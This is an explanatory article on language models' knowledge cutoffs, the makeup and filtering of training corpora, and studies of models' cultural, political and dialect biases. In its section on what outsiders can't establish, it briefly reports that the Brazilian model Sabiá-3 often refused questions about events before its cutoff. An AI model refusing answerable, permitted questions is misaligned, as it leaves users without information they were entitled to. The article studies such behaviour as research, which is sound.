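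Those patterns tend to suggest too early a cutoff. People go on writing about an event for years, so the last months before any cutoff look sparse compared with earlier ones. The corpus may also contain statements by and about earlier chatbots. The answer from OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was September 2021, which was the cutoff of the company's much older GPT-3.5 Turbo. That answer may well have come from text about the older model.

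A correct answer doesn't have to come from the weights either. *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) points out that the standard template wrapped around a user's message to Llama contains a line giving December 2023 as the model's knowledge cutoff. Llama may have matched Meta's date perfectly just by copying that line. Such a line doesn't guarantee the right answer, though. The gpt-oss template also has one, although the service that Pęzik and colleagues used may have left it out.

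A user could instead ask whether the model knows a particular fact. Qian and colleagues tested this by letting models label each answer "I know this value" or "I do not know this value". GPT-5 labelled only 38% of the full set of facts as known, yet it answered 61% of the others correctly. Llama 3.3 70B, by contrast, kept labelling facts as known up to early 2023, almost two years past the point where its accuracy had fallen to the level of guessing. The labels are still somewhat informative. GPT-4o was right about 83% of the facts it labelled as known and 34% of the rest. Such labels may help a user decide which answers to check first, but they can't establish where a model's knowledge stops.

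### Answers from beyond the edge

When asked about events after its knowledge ends, a model may decline to answer, repeat something that used to be true, or make something up. How often it declines depends heavily on the model. After the last break in their scores, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash declined to answer 99% of the news questions and the small Gemma 3 4B only 13%, although the prompt told every model to write "I don't know" when it didn't know the answer.

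Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, sorted the wrong answers by where they might have come from. In Eastmere, where Osei is now mayor and the corpus ended while Lindqvist was in office, their categories work like this:

- *Stale recall*: the model names Hale, whose term had already ended by the cutoff.
- *Obsolete-current*: the model names Lindqvist, who was mayor at the cutoff.
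- *Confabulation*: the model names someone who, according to the records, never held the office.

Only the obsolete-current answer follows directly from the cutoff. In stale recall, the model gives an outdated answer about something that had already changed before its training data ended, as expected if the data contains more old copies than new ones.

The researchers drew 3,511 questions about heads of government, sports coaches, chairs of organizations and company owners from Wikidata, an open database that records who held a position and when. When asked who coaches the football club Paris Saint-Germain in 2026, Llama 2 named Thomas Tuchel, who had left before the model's cutoff in September 2022. For the coach of NK Lokomotiva, it gave a name that matched nobody in Wikidata's record of the club. An unmatched name doesn't prove that the model invented it, because Wikidata may be missing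 a coach or a spelling.

The study found almost no sign that a model is less sure of itself when its information is old. If it were, software could use that doubt to decide which questions to send to a search engine. The study scored each warning signal by how often it was stronger for a fact that had changed since the cutoff than for one that had not, so 50% is chance. Signals based on the model's confidence, consistency or likely correctness averaged 49 to 56%.

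A simple classifier that read the model's internal activations reached 80 to 93%. The changes happened after training, so the classifier can't have detected them. It more likely picked up signs that a fact was of the kind that changes, or that the model's information about it was running out. The first explains only part of the result, because a formula based on how often each position had changed hands scored 71% on the questions where it applied, compared with about 91% for the classifier.

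If software could look up only a fifth of the questions, choosing them with the classifier would catch 63% of the outdated answers, compared with 45% for a common measure of uncertainty. The classifier can't supply the new answer, and using it requires access to a model's internals. The six models tested were small, with at most nine billion weights, so larger ones may give clearer outward signs that an answer is outdated.

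### Outdated medical advice

Outdated medical answers can do harm. *Do Knowledge Cutoffs Drive Clinical Accuracy?* (2025) tested five models on 363 multiple-choice questions about the differences between the August 2021 and June 2023 versions of the Infectious Diseases Society of America's COVID-19 treatment guidelines. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 13B, with cutoffs before the newer version, did significantly worse than GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 70B, which all scored over 90%.

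The study attributes the gap to the age of the training data and not to model size alone. Comparing five models can't really separate these two causes, because the three with later data were also more capable in general, and their cutoffs are only presumed. Llama 3.3 70B did well on a COVID treatment guideline from June 2023, although its knowledge of monthly financial figures ended two years earlier. This may be because COVID treatment was discussed much more widely in that period than monthly exchange rates.

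For less prominent guidelines, *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) instead found that accuracy fell gradually as the guidelines got newer, with no sharp drop at the cutoff. Its 721 questions, written from successive versions of guidelines on many conditions, offered the current advice, the outdated advice, two wrong options and "I don't know". GPT-5 chose the current advice 71% of the time and the outdated advice 15% of the time, while Llama 3.1 8B chose them 55% and 25% of the time.

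Guan and colleagues suggest that newer guidelines are rarer in the training text, since doctors and researchers have had less time to cite them. A clinician may therefore need to include a guideline in the prompt even if it was published two years before the model's cutoff.

### What outsiders can't establish

Outsiders can't check an estimate for a closed model against its training data. Cheng and colleagues also ran their method on Mistral, Llama 2 and Gemma, whose weights are public but whose training text isn't. Mistral and Llama 2 seemed to lag well behind on Wikipedia, while Gemma matched versions from around 2021. The researchers left these results out of the main paper because they couldn't confirm them. Marone told Ai2 that the team "can't verify our findings like we could for Olmo", Ai2's own family of models, whose training data is public. Anthropic describes the training data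 for Claude Sonnet 5.5 in far too general terms for anyone to count old and new copies of a page.

A wrong answer can also have several causes. The fact may be absent from the corpus, or so rare there that the model barely learned it. Post-training may have taught the model to refuse. In *TiEBe* (2025), a test on notable events around the world, the Brazilian model Sabiá-3 often refused to answer even when the event came before its reported cutoff. Or the model may know about a change but give the older fact by default. *ViAdminShift* (2026), which tested models on Vietnam's 2025 redrawing of its administrative map, warns that questions that don't mention the reform would make most of the models that know about it look outdated. Questions that do mention it would overstate how current an answer a user gets after typing in an old address.

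The match for GPT-4o is therefore less conclusive than it looks. Its scores collapse in October 2023, the cutoff OpenAI states, but from then on it refuses 99% of the questions. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a model's knowledge can extend a few months past its stated cutoff, and a test that counts refusals as missing knowledge would miss those months.

Correct answers are more informative. If a model with no access to search gets a run of unpredictable questions right, the information must have reached its weights, so its training data can't end before the latest of those events. The data also can't extend past the release date, provided the company doesn't quietly update the model afterwards. GPT-6 Astra has a reported cutoff of 30 April 2026, but without relying on OpenAI's word, an outsider can be sure only that the training data ended before the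 release on 3 September.

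## Counting who wrote the training text

Outsiders can't count the writers behind the newest Claude or GPT models, but they can download an open corpus and count its contents. These counts help show how hard it is to reweight a model with a prompt. In the Bayesian account, the starting odds against a user in Chennai depend on how much text each kind of writer contributed.

Writers drop out of the training text at several stages. Many people publish little or nothing online. A crawler fetches only part of the web, filters discard much of what it fetched, and the developer decides how often the model trains on each remaining source.

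### Writers on websites, Wikipedia and Reddit

*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) examined who makes websites, using the pages where people and companies introduce themselves. The pages came from 10.3 million English-language sites in Common Crawl's archives from 2020 to 2023. About three quarters of the sites belonged to organizations. Software assigned a country to 6.5 million of the sites, mostly the United States or the United Kingdom, with India third. Among individuals, the most common occupations were in the arts, design and media. Many writers of English web text are therefore businesses, or professionals presenting their work.

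Wikipedia matters more than its size suggests, because developers often repeat it in a training corpus and use it as an example of good writing. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) cites research from 2009 and 2017 showing that relatively few people write most of Wikipedia, although anyone can edit it. The paper also cites work from 2013 and 2018 documenting a persistent gender imbalance among editors, and a 2020 analysis that found fewer editors in rural areas. Seven of the ten people mentioned most often in English Wikipedia were US presidents.

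Reddit's users have influenced training text mainly by choosing links. For GPT-2, OpenAI collected web pages linked from Reddit posts with at least three upvotes. According to 2016 figures quoted by Gururangan and colleagues, 71% of Reddit users were male, 59% were aged 18 to 29, and 43% called themselves liberal, compared with 19% conservative. Those figures are ten years old and describe the people who picked the pages, who had seldom written them. In OpenWebText, an open reconstruction of OpenAI's collection, 1% of the 311,000 web domains supplied 75% of the documents. The BBC and the Guardian supplied the most.

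Some recent pages have no human author, or only a partial one. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that in August 2026 about 24% of crawlable pages contained text that a language model had written or edited. The estimate comes from running AI detectors on 5.1 million pages from 2019 to 2026 and correcting for the detectors' errors. The share has grown by about 8 percentage points a year since January 2025 and is higher in English than in other languages. The share was 27.5% on the sites with the fewest important links, such as those of hair salons and roofing contractors, and 11.6% on the most central sites. Local businesses might have supplied some of the web's most local writing, but their pages are now the most likely to carry the patterns of earlier models.

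### What the crawler brings back

Common Crawl cites a Mozilla Foundation study which found that at least 64% of 47 language models from 2019 to 2023 were trained on filtered versions of Common Crawl's archive. The crawler prioritizes addresses near the center of the web's network of links, so a site that few others link to is less likely to be included.

The ending of a web address gives a rough idea of where a page comes from. Common Crawl publishes these shares by year, and the 2026 figures run up to the March crawl:

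| Domain ending | Share of pages, 2016 | Share of pages, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| .com and .net | 68.2% | 45.0% |
| European | 12.8% | 29.7% |
| Asian | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| .org | 9.0% | 5.5% |
| South American | 0.8% | 3.0% |
| North American | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| Oceanian | 1.1% | 1.5% |
| African | 0.2% | 0.6% |

The table's 1.6% for North America doesn't measure how much of the web North Americans wrote, because American sites mostly use .com, which belongs to no country. A newspaper in Lagos can use .com too, so Africa's 0.6% is probably an undercount, but the table doesn't show by how much.

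Other clues in the address help only a little. In *FineWeb-CLaR*, Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues (2026) tried to assign a region to all 30.9 billion documents in FineWeb (English) and FineWeb-2 (other languages), two open corpora built from Common Crawl. They used country endings, language codes inside addresses and a table of known sites, but could place only 25.6% of the documents. Even among their most confident labels, only 41% matched the region declared on the page. The largest group was British English, with 1.33 billion documents, probably because many British sites use .uk while American ones are harder to place. They warn against reading the labels as authors' locations.

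Their counts do suggest that large regions are rarely missing entirely. The researchers sorted documents into 14 cultural topics, such as knowledge, values and artifacts, and found at least 50 documents for every combination of topic and world region. The sorting was unreliable, but this result held when they simulated its errors. Fifty documents among 30.9 billion is still very little for a model to learn from, and some groups within regions have hardly more, such as the 546 documents found in Chichewa from Malawi. For most groups, then, the prior odds in the Bayesian account are very low but not zero, so a prompt has some learned material to draw on, though possibly not much.

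Language is easier to count than place. Wilson, Mair and colleagues (2026), in *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI*, set Common Crawl's language shares beside estimates of how many people speak each language:

| Language | Share of pages | Share of people who speak it | Pages relative to speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 42.1% | 18.5% | 2.3 |
| Chinese | 5.6% | 14.3% | 0.4 |
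| Arabic | 0.7% | 4.1% | 0.2 |

English has about 13 times as many pages per speaker as Arabic. Russian has 6.5% of pages, German 5.7%, Japanese 5.6%, and French and Spanish 4.4% each. English makes up slightly less of Common Crawl's separate news archive, where *Infini-News* (2026) counts about 507 million English articles out of 1.36 billion, or 37%.

Software assigns these language labels, and it makes mistakes. Common Crawl's *CommonLID* (Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that labelled an English citation of a Nigerian news article as Dagbani, a language of northern Ghana. Using web text labelled by speakers of 109 languages, the paper found that earlier tests had overestimated detectors' accuracy for many of these languages. Detectors for small languages often learn from religious texts because little else is available, so they may recognize a language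 in a Bible translation but miss it in a teenager's blog.

A page's language also doesn't show who wrote it. OBDILCI's *WWW State of Multilingualism* (2026) estimates that 15% of websites are multilingual, with an average of five languages each. A company in California can publish its help pages in Arabic without employing an Arabic-speaking writer.

The crawler's selection also changes over time. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) tracks state media in FineWeb, where they make up 0.2 to 0.4% of pages. Government-controlled outlets supplied 39% of these pages in an early 2013 crawl and 93% in mid-2025. This increase came mainly from the near disappearance of state media with editorial independence. State media's total share fell by about half over the same period, so controlled outlets' share of the whole corpus stayed roughly constant. The independent outlets may have blocked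 the crawler, but this can't be confirmed from the counts.

### From 42% English to 90%

Early chatbots were trained on text that was far more English than the web. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, list English shares of about 93% for OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, and 90% for Meta's Llama 2, from 2023. Both shares are more than twice that of Common Crawl today, so most of the difference must come from what developers did after the crawl. These figures are too old to be a good guide to the models of late 2026, whose developers don't publish such shares.

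Much of that English follows American conventions. Nayeem and Rafiei compiled 1,813 pairs such as "color" and "colour" and counted both forms in six pretraining corpora. American spellings made up 73% of the matches in Wikipedia, the lowest share, and 87% in a collection of books, the highest. Where American and British English use different words, the American share was 61 to 75%. They also found that American forms were the majority in all 21 public post-training datasets they checked, at 76% overall and 87% in examples of preferred safe answers. Post-training on such data would do little to correct the imbalance.

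Spelling is a clue to which convention a writer follows, not to the writer's nationality. Writers in India and Nigeria often follow British usage, people anywhere may accept an American spellchecker's suggestions, and some British publishers use "-ize".

### How a quality filter works

Raw web text is full of menus, spam and repeated notices, so developers need a cheap way to score billions of pages. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a simple classifier to tell two piles of text apart. One pile held Wikipedia, books and pages popular on Reddit, which served as examples of quality. The other held random pages from Common Crawl. Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt the filter from OpenAI's description, with 240 million words in each pile. It computes

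P(high quality) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + Σ wⱼxⱼ)))

where xⱼ measures how often word or phrase j occurs on a page, and the classifier learns the constant b and the weights wⱼ. A phrase that is more common in the first pile tends to get a positive weight. A page therefore scores well if it uses the vocabulary of encyclopedias, books and news, whether or not it is accurate. When the researchers scored articles from reliable and unreliable news outlets, they found no significant difference.

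To see whose writing scores badly, they ran the filter on 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 US high schools and compared each school's average score with local census data. With other factors held constant, a school in an entirely rural county scored about 7 points out of 100 below one in an entirely urban county, and a school in an area with twice the home values scored one point higher. Larger schools and those in areas with more college graduates also scored higher. Together, these factors explained only 14% of the differences between schools' scores. The sample included only schools that used one website template.

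Subject matter had much larger effects. Among opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food, and using "I" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points. A filter like this removes a disproportionate amount of informal, first-person writing about meals, which could teach a model what people eat for breakfast. It would probably be more likely to keep an encyclopedia's definition of idli than a Chennai student's complaint about the idli in the canteen.

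### Whose pages the filters remove

Lucy and colleagues tested ten filters on the websites whose makers had described themselves. For most of the filters, they checked whose pages scored in the top and bottom tenth. If occupation made no difference, 10% of each occupation's pages would fall in each tenth. With a classifier trained on pages linked from Reddit, 43% of game developers' pages were in the top tenth, and 31% of home inspectors' pages were in the bottom tenth. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations scored slightly lower on quality filters. Contrary to expectation, most filters kept individuals' pages more often than organizations' pages, and a country's economic output had no significant relation to the scores of its pages.

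Regional differences were largest with the filters meant to keep only English. One widely used detector was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from East Asia as one from Northern Europe, although every page in the sample had already passed a check for English. Detectors mistook product names, personal names and places for another language, and some pages mixed English with Chinese or another local language. Asian sites still had the lowest scores after the researchers accounted for topic and length. A set of simple rules on length, repetition and symbols produced a smaller gap, removing 30% of pages from Southern Asia and 26% from Northern America. Filtering alone would make Chennai somewhat rarer in an English corpus, but the imbalance is already large before any filter runs.

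For some groups the loss is much greater. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) searched 12 corpora for African American Language, a variety of English that many Black Americans use. One of them, Google's C4, has versions with and without a filter that drops pages containing certain offensive words. By the paper's counts, the filter removed 37% of the documents that a classifier had identified as African American Language, but only about 8% of all documents. In a separate test, 13 of 16 filters were more likely to remove African American Language than mainstream white American English.

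Three native speakers of African American Language read a sample of the documents and found that the classifier was wrong about more than half of them. Of the texts in the filtered C4 where they did see features of the language, they judged 51% unlikely to come from a native speaker. Most of those seemed machine-written, and others included companies' social media posts. A prompt that names the group may therefore produce an outsider's imitation of its language.

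Quality filters are poor at removing harmful text, which is one reason developers give for filtering. In *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025), a classifier based on OpenWebText removed 45% of sentences but left 69% of those that other filters had flagged as harmful. Removing the same share of sentences at random would have left 55% of the flagged ones.

### Newer corpora

Hugging Face released FineWeb in 2024. According to *GneissWeb* (2025), it blocked a list of adult sites, used an English detector, removed near-copies, and applied rules against repetitive or badly formed text. It didn't use a classifier trained on Wikipedia or Reddit links. For FineWeb-Edu, a stricter version, Meta's Llama 3 rated sample pages for educational value, and a classifier trained on those ratings selected 1.3 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens.

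This change of method didn't make the selection broader. Deas and colleagues identified African American Language in 0.0009% of FineWeb-Edu's documents, the lowest share in any corpus they examined, against 0.03% in FineWeb and 0.18% in the lightly filtered RedPajama-v2. Their classifier's errors make each figure doubtful, but those errors alone can't easily explain the 200-fold range between corpora.

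Other projects try to widen coverage. *Apertus* (2025), which describes a multilingual model, selected text by quality score in only 20 large languages, keeping the top 10% or 33% of documents. It sampled every other language at random, which keeps more kinds of writers but also more junk. Its source, FineWeb-2, covers languages unevenly. Russian and Mandarin Chinese each supply about 13% of its documents, and Standard Arabic supplies 1.3%.

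*GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026) presents a collection that prioritizes Dutch and includes only permissively licensed text. One of its components takes openly licensed pages from seven crawls in eight languages, and 93 million of those pages are in English. Requiring a license also excludes writers who never thought to put one on their pages.

Common Crawl (2024) acknowledged that its data "has always been biased towards English" and asked speakers of other languages to suggest websites. Vaughan (2025), an engineer there, reported that 67 people had contributed more than 4,700 addresses. Each address can lead the crawler to many more pages, but the list is tiny compared with a crawl of two billion pages.

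### How often the model sees each source

After filtering, a developer can repeat some sources and use only part of others. Suppose a corpus has 98 billion tokens of general web text and 2 billion from an encyclopedia. If the developer includes the encyclopedia three times, its share of the training text rises from 2% to 5.8%, and its editors gain influence over the model. The Pile repeats Wikipedia in this way.

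Developers can also add text that was never on the web. According to Wilson and colleagues, AI models generated around 40% of the roughly 10 trillion tokens used to pretrain Microsoft's Phi-4. A count of languages and domains on the web would miss this text.

Leading laboratories don't publish how they mix their sources. Counts of open corpora therefore show which groups are likely to be scarce in a commercial model's training text, but not how much the developer has raised or lowered their share.

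### The missing author

The biggest gap in this evidence is that web text almost never comes with a record of its author's age, gender, class or home. Lucy and colleagues had self-descriptions from millions of sites but left out race and gender, because people seldom state them there and guessing would invite errors. Researchers instead use language, spelling and domain names, which describe the page rather than its author. *AtlasNLP* (2026), an audit of the countries that language datasets represent, usefully separates documented countries from those its curators inferred.

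These substitutes are worst at showing differences within a country. An English-language page with an Indian address may come from a software company in Bengaluru or a retired teacher in a village near Madurai, and a count by language and country puts both in the same category.

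## Testing whose assumptions models show by default

Researchers give a model the questionnaires that pollsters use to test whether its defaults lean towards the views of the people who wrote most of its corpus. The answers show how far a prompt would have to shift those defaults.

### Comparing a model with a poll

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) sets out a method that many later studies follow. Researchers give the model a multiple-choice question from a survey and record the probability it assigns to each answer. If the developer doesn't reveal probabilities, they can ask the question many times and count the answers. They then measure how far the model's distribution of answers is from that of each group of people who took the survey.

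Suppose a survey asks how important it is for grown children to live near their parents:

| | Very | Fairly | Not very | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| Group B | 20% | 30% | 30% | 20% |
| Model | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |

The measure should take account of the order of the answers, since "fairly" is closer to "very" than "not at all" is. Santurkar and colleagues therefore used the 1-Wasserstein distance, W, which adds up the differences between two sets of running totals. The model's running totals are 10, 30 and 60%, and group A's are 40, 70 and 90%, so W = 0.3 + 0.4 + 0.3 = 1. For group B, W is 0.5. With N possible answers, the score for one question is

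alignment = 1 − W / (N − 1)

and the researcher averages it over all the questions. A score of 1 means identical answers. Here the model scores 0.67 with group A and 0.83 with group B, so its answers are closer to group B's.

Santurkar and colleagues compared the answers of nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with those of the US public and 60 groups within it. They used 1,498 questions from 15 Pew Research Center polls, on subjects from guns to privacy. Every group's answers were closer to those of the public as a whole than any model's were. For most models, the gap with the public was about as large as the one between Democrats and Republicans on climate change.

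The models did not all lean the same way. These are the scores of an OpenAI base model and a post-trained one:

| Group | davinci (base) | text-davinci-003 (post-trained) |
|---|---|---|
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |

The base model's answers were slightly closer to those of poorer people, and the post-trained model's to those of richer and more liberal people. The post-trained model was also further from every group than the base model was, partly because it usually put more than 99% of the probability on a single answer. Its answers almost always expressed approval of Joe Biden, while real liberals disagree among themselves. On religion, its answers were closest to those of conservatives.

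The groups it matched best were similar to the workers OpenAI had reported hiring to rate an earlier model's answers. These workers were mostly young and college-educated, and hardly any were over 65, an age group that all nine models matched badly. Santurkar and colleagues did not conclude that the raters caused the lean, because OpenAI hadn't disclosed the data or workers behind the models they tested.

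### Which countries models resemble

Testing whether a model leans towards Americans requires survey answers from other countries too. In *Which Humans?*, Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023) therefore gave OpenAI's GPT the World Values Survey, which asks people around the world about family, religion, trust and politics. They collected 1,000 answers per question and compared them with those of 94,278 people in 65 nations. GPT's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States and Uruguay, and least similar to those of people in countries such as Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan. Across the 49 nations with data on cultural distance from the United States, more distant nations tended to give answers less like GPT's (a correlation of −0.70).

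Two other tasks tested GPT's default assumptions without asking for opinions. In one, GPT had to say which two of three things, such as shampoo, hair and beard, were most closely related. People in Western countries tend to pair hair with beard because they belong to the same category, while people in many other places tend to pair hair with shampoo because they are used together. GPT's choices were closest to those of people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland. In the other task, GPT listed ten ways an average person might complete the sentence "I am…". It mostly gave personal traits, as Westerners do, and seldom family or social roles.

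Atari and colleagues think the training text is the most likely cause, but they didn't test this. A nation's similarity to GPT also correlated with its income per person (0.85) and its share of internet users (0.69). Rich countries tend to be more online and culturally closer to the United States, and they are home to most of the companies that build and tune models. Correlations across countries can't separate these explanations.

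Comparing Chinese and American models partly tests whether a model's default assumptions depend on where it was made. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared ten models from Chinese companies, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, with ten from American companies, including Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1. In one questionnaire, the models and thousands of people rated how justifiable 19 actions are, from divorce to the death penalty. The study scored the similarity of two sets of ratings by how closely they matched in where they placed the actions relative to each other, with 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relation. On average, models were 0.30 more similar to Americans than to Chinese people. The gap was only 0.03 smaller for models from Chinese companies, although the Chinese government requires models to embed socialist values.

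A second questionnaire, on moral concerns such as loyalty and purity, gave the same result but is a weaker test, because even the average Chinese answer was slightly more similar to individual Americans' answers than to individual Chinese people's. This gap was still much larger for each of the 20 models.

### What an English question implies

On the Bayesian account, a question in English is evidence about who is asking. If a model has no other information about the user, leaning towards English-speaking countries is reasonable, and a tester who counts this as bias may be penalizing a sensible guess.

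Haslett and colleagues largely avoided this problem by comparing Chinese people with models' answers in Chinese, and Americans with models' answers in English. The American lean remained, and using a group's own language made the models' ratings of the 19 actions only about 0.04 more similar to that group's. The guess would also have to be specifically that the user is American, although most English speakers live outside the United States.

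Guesses about who the user is can't explain a model's answers about people in general either. When GPT describes how an average person would complete "I am…", its answer shouldn't depend on whether the request comes from Ohio or Chennai. A default that suits most of a company's users may be defensible, but using it to describe people in general is still a mistake.

### Answers that change with the format

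A more damaging objection is that a questionnaire may not measure opinions in a language model at all. A model that ignores the question about grown children and gives each of the four answers a probability of 25% would score 0.83 with group A and 0.97 with group B, although it represents neither. The score with group B is higher only because that group's answers are more evenly spread.

In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) asked 43 models 25 questions from a US Census Bureau survey and found that the models tended strongly to choose whichever answer was labelled A. When the researchers averaged over different answer orders to cancel such biases, the base models' answers were close to an even split on every question. Post-trained models' answers varied more from question to question, but even GPT-4's were closer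 to the American population's than to an even split on only six questions.

A model has no sex or health insurance, so near-random answers to census questions about them are unsurprising. But the researchers found the same pattern in opinion surveys, including the Pew polls. Santurkar and colleagues had reported that base models best matched people who were poorer, politically moderate, and Protestant or Catholic. Those groups' answers are the most evenly spread in the polls, while the answers of people who are over 65 or widowed are among the least even. Santurkar and colleagues had checked that their results held when the answer options were reordered, but that check can't detect this problem because an even split stays even in any order. Their findings about base models are therefore weak evidence about who wrote the corpus.

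The average similarity was 0.43, so random answering can't explain the result for Chinese and American models. Random ratings of the 19 actions would have no consistent relation to either nation's ratings, so their similarity to both would be near 0.

Models' answers can also depend on details that shouldn't matter. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 opinion questions with data from 15 countries. They reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for an option's text instead of its number. These changes often shifted the models' answers by more than the typical difference between countries.

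Khan and colleagues then re-examined a finding by Mazeika and colleagues that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on nationality. The original experiment made the model choose between saving people in one country and people in another. When Khan and colleagues offered a scale with a "no preference" option, GPT-4o chose that option for every pair of countries. Without it, a ranking of countries appeared. The ranking may still matter for tasks that force a choice, but it doesn't describe what the model does when it can stay neutral. Khan and colleagues also warn against concluding that cultural tests are fundamentally invalid, since their own experiments were limited too.

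Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, addressed the objection by measuring how much of the result is noise. They tested twelve models from American, European, Chinese and Saudi-Chinese developers on ten questions, with 30 versions of the instructions. They placed the models on a well-known map of countries whose axes run from concern with survival to self-expression and from traditional to secular values. An earlier study by Tao and colleagues had put GPT models near English-speaking and Protestant European countries.

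For 49 of the 117 model-question pairs that could be assessed, rewording and rerunning the question caused more variation than there was between models. A friendly or combative tone moved one model by 2.4 units, about as far as some countries are from each other. Still, all ten models that answered enough questions landed in the self-expression half of the map, where Western countries tend to be. Tailoring answers to a presumed English-speaking user wouldn't justify this lean, because the instructions asked for the answers of a human being, often an average or typical one.

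The general direction is therefore much better established than any model's exact position. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the newest model in these comparisons, was less extreme on the self-expression axis than GPT-4o (1.28 against 3.66), although noise may account for some of the difference. None of the studies covers GPT-6 Astra or the Claude Fable models.

### Judgements about dialect

A survey asks for opinions openly, so a model can give the answer its developer trained it to give. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann et al., 2024) used a less direct test. Sociolinguists sometimes play recordings of the same message in two dialects and ask listeners to describe the speakers. The paper's written version of this test gives a model tweets in African American English or standard American English and asks it to describe the writer.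 Some of the tweets come in pairs with the same meaning, and the prompt doesn't mention race.

Stanford HAI's *Covert Racism in AI* describes tests of models from GPT-2 to GPT-4. When the prompt named African Americans, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced only positive words, such as "brilliant". When the prompt merely contained African American English, they produced negative ones, such as "lazy". Dialect also predicted the models' judgments of a speaker's suitability for jobs and likely criminality.

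A prompt can therefore produce opposite results depending on whether the user names her group or reveals it through how she writes. On the Bayesian account, both are clues to who is writing, but a sentence that names a group may also resemble the text developers used to train the model to avoid offence. That training doesn't protect a user who reveals her group only through her normal way of writing.

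*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) returned to the question after many newer models had been released, and used ratings on a scale instead of single words. The bias was stronger when a model compared the two versions of a tweet side by side than when it rated each alone. The size of a dialect bias thus depends on the format, as survey answers do. An employer who uses a model to rank applicants against each other may get more dialect bias than one who has the model score them separately.

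*Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (2026) found that models could recognize features of the dialect but overwhelmingly used mainstream American English when they continued conversations in it without instructions about style. A version of Gemini Flash that reasons before answering used fewer features of the dialect than the version that doesn't. These results show that a model can detect who is probably writing and still default to the majority's way of speaking. This default isn't necessarily a fault, because some users may prefer a standard reply.

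### English inside the model

A bias towards English-language writers could also arise from how a model processes other languages. Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, examined this in four open models with a technique called the logit lens. A model computes its next word in a series of layers, and the lens shows which word the model would produce if it stopped at an intermediate layer.

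While Llama 3.1 70B was writing a French sentence about a boat on a lake, the lens showed the English words for water, lake and sun before the French ones appeared. Small grammatical words such as "du" did not pass through English. The researchers had each model generate 720 sentences and counted how many words had an English equivalent in the intermediate layers. For Mandarin, they found:

| Model | Languages in its training, as listed in the study | Words that passed through English |
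|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 1 | 71% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 5 | 69% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8 | 55% |
| Aya 23 35B | 23 | 41% |

The model trained on the most languages used English least, which is consistent with the habit coming from the training corpus. But four models are too few to establish this, and Schut and colleagues suggest that model size may also matter.

The lens only shows that English-like patterns are present, not that the model relies on them. To test whether it does, the researchers tried to steer the model's next sentence towards a topic, such as animals, by adding a vector representing that topic to the model's intermediate state. Vectors made from English text generally worked better than vectors made from text in the language the model was writing in.

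*When Language Shapes Thought* (2025), which tested models on factual questions, reached a different conclusion. GPT and Gemini answered more accurately in the original language than in English translation, and the paper describes models as processing text largely in the language of the input. The two studies used different models and measured different things, so they could both be right. A model might use English as an intermediate step in producing the word for water, but recall a fact about a Korean festival best in Korean.

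Neither result shows that processing a request in English introduces American assumptions. If a Tamil request for a breakfast scene passes through something like the English word "breakfast", eggs could become more likely, but the model could equally combine the English concept with what it has learned about Chennai. Schut and colleagues tested words and topics and did not test cultural defaults.

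### From correlation to cause

To connect a model's political lean to its training text, researchers have to measure both. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) did this for three open model families, OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* They sampled documents from the training text and used other language models to classify whether each supported or opposed eight kinds of policy, such as a larger welfare state or tighter limits on migration. They also gave the trained models 239 statements from European voting guides, such as one in favor of free childcare. To reduce the effects of wording, they used 72 versions of every statement and sampled 30 answers to each.

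The stances in the text and in the models' answers had an average correlation of 0.88 across the eight policies. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every corpus, by a factor of 1.7 to 2.6 in pretraining text. The base models' answers also mostly leaned left.

This is good evidence that default opinions resemble the balance of opinion in the corpus, but much weaker evidence that a particular corpus produced them. With eight policies, a correlation has only eight data points, and the pretraining corpora were so alike (0.96 on average) that a model would probably correlate almost as well with another model's corpus as with its own. Ceron and colleagues stress that they didn't establish cause, which would require changing the text and training again.

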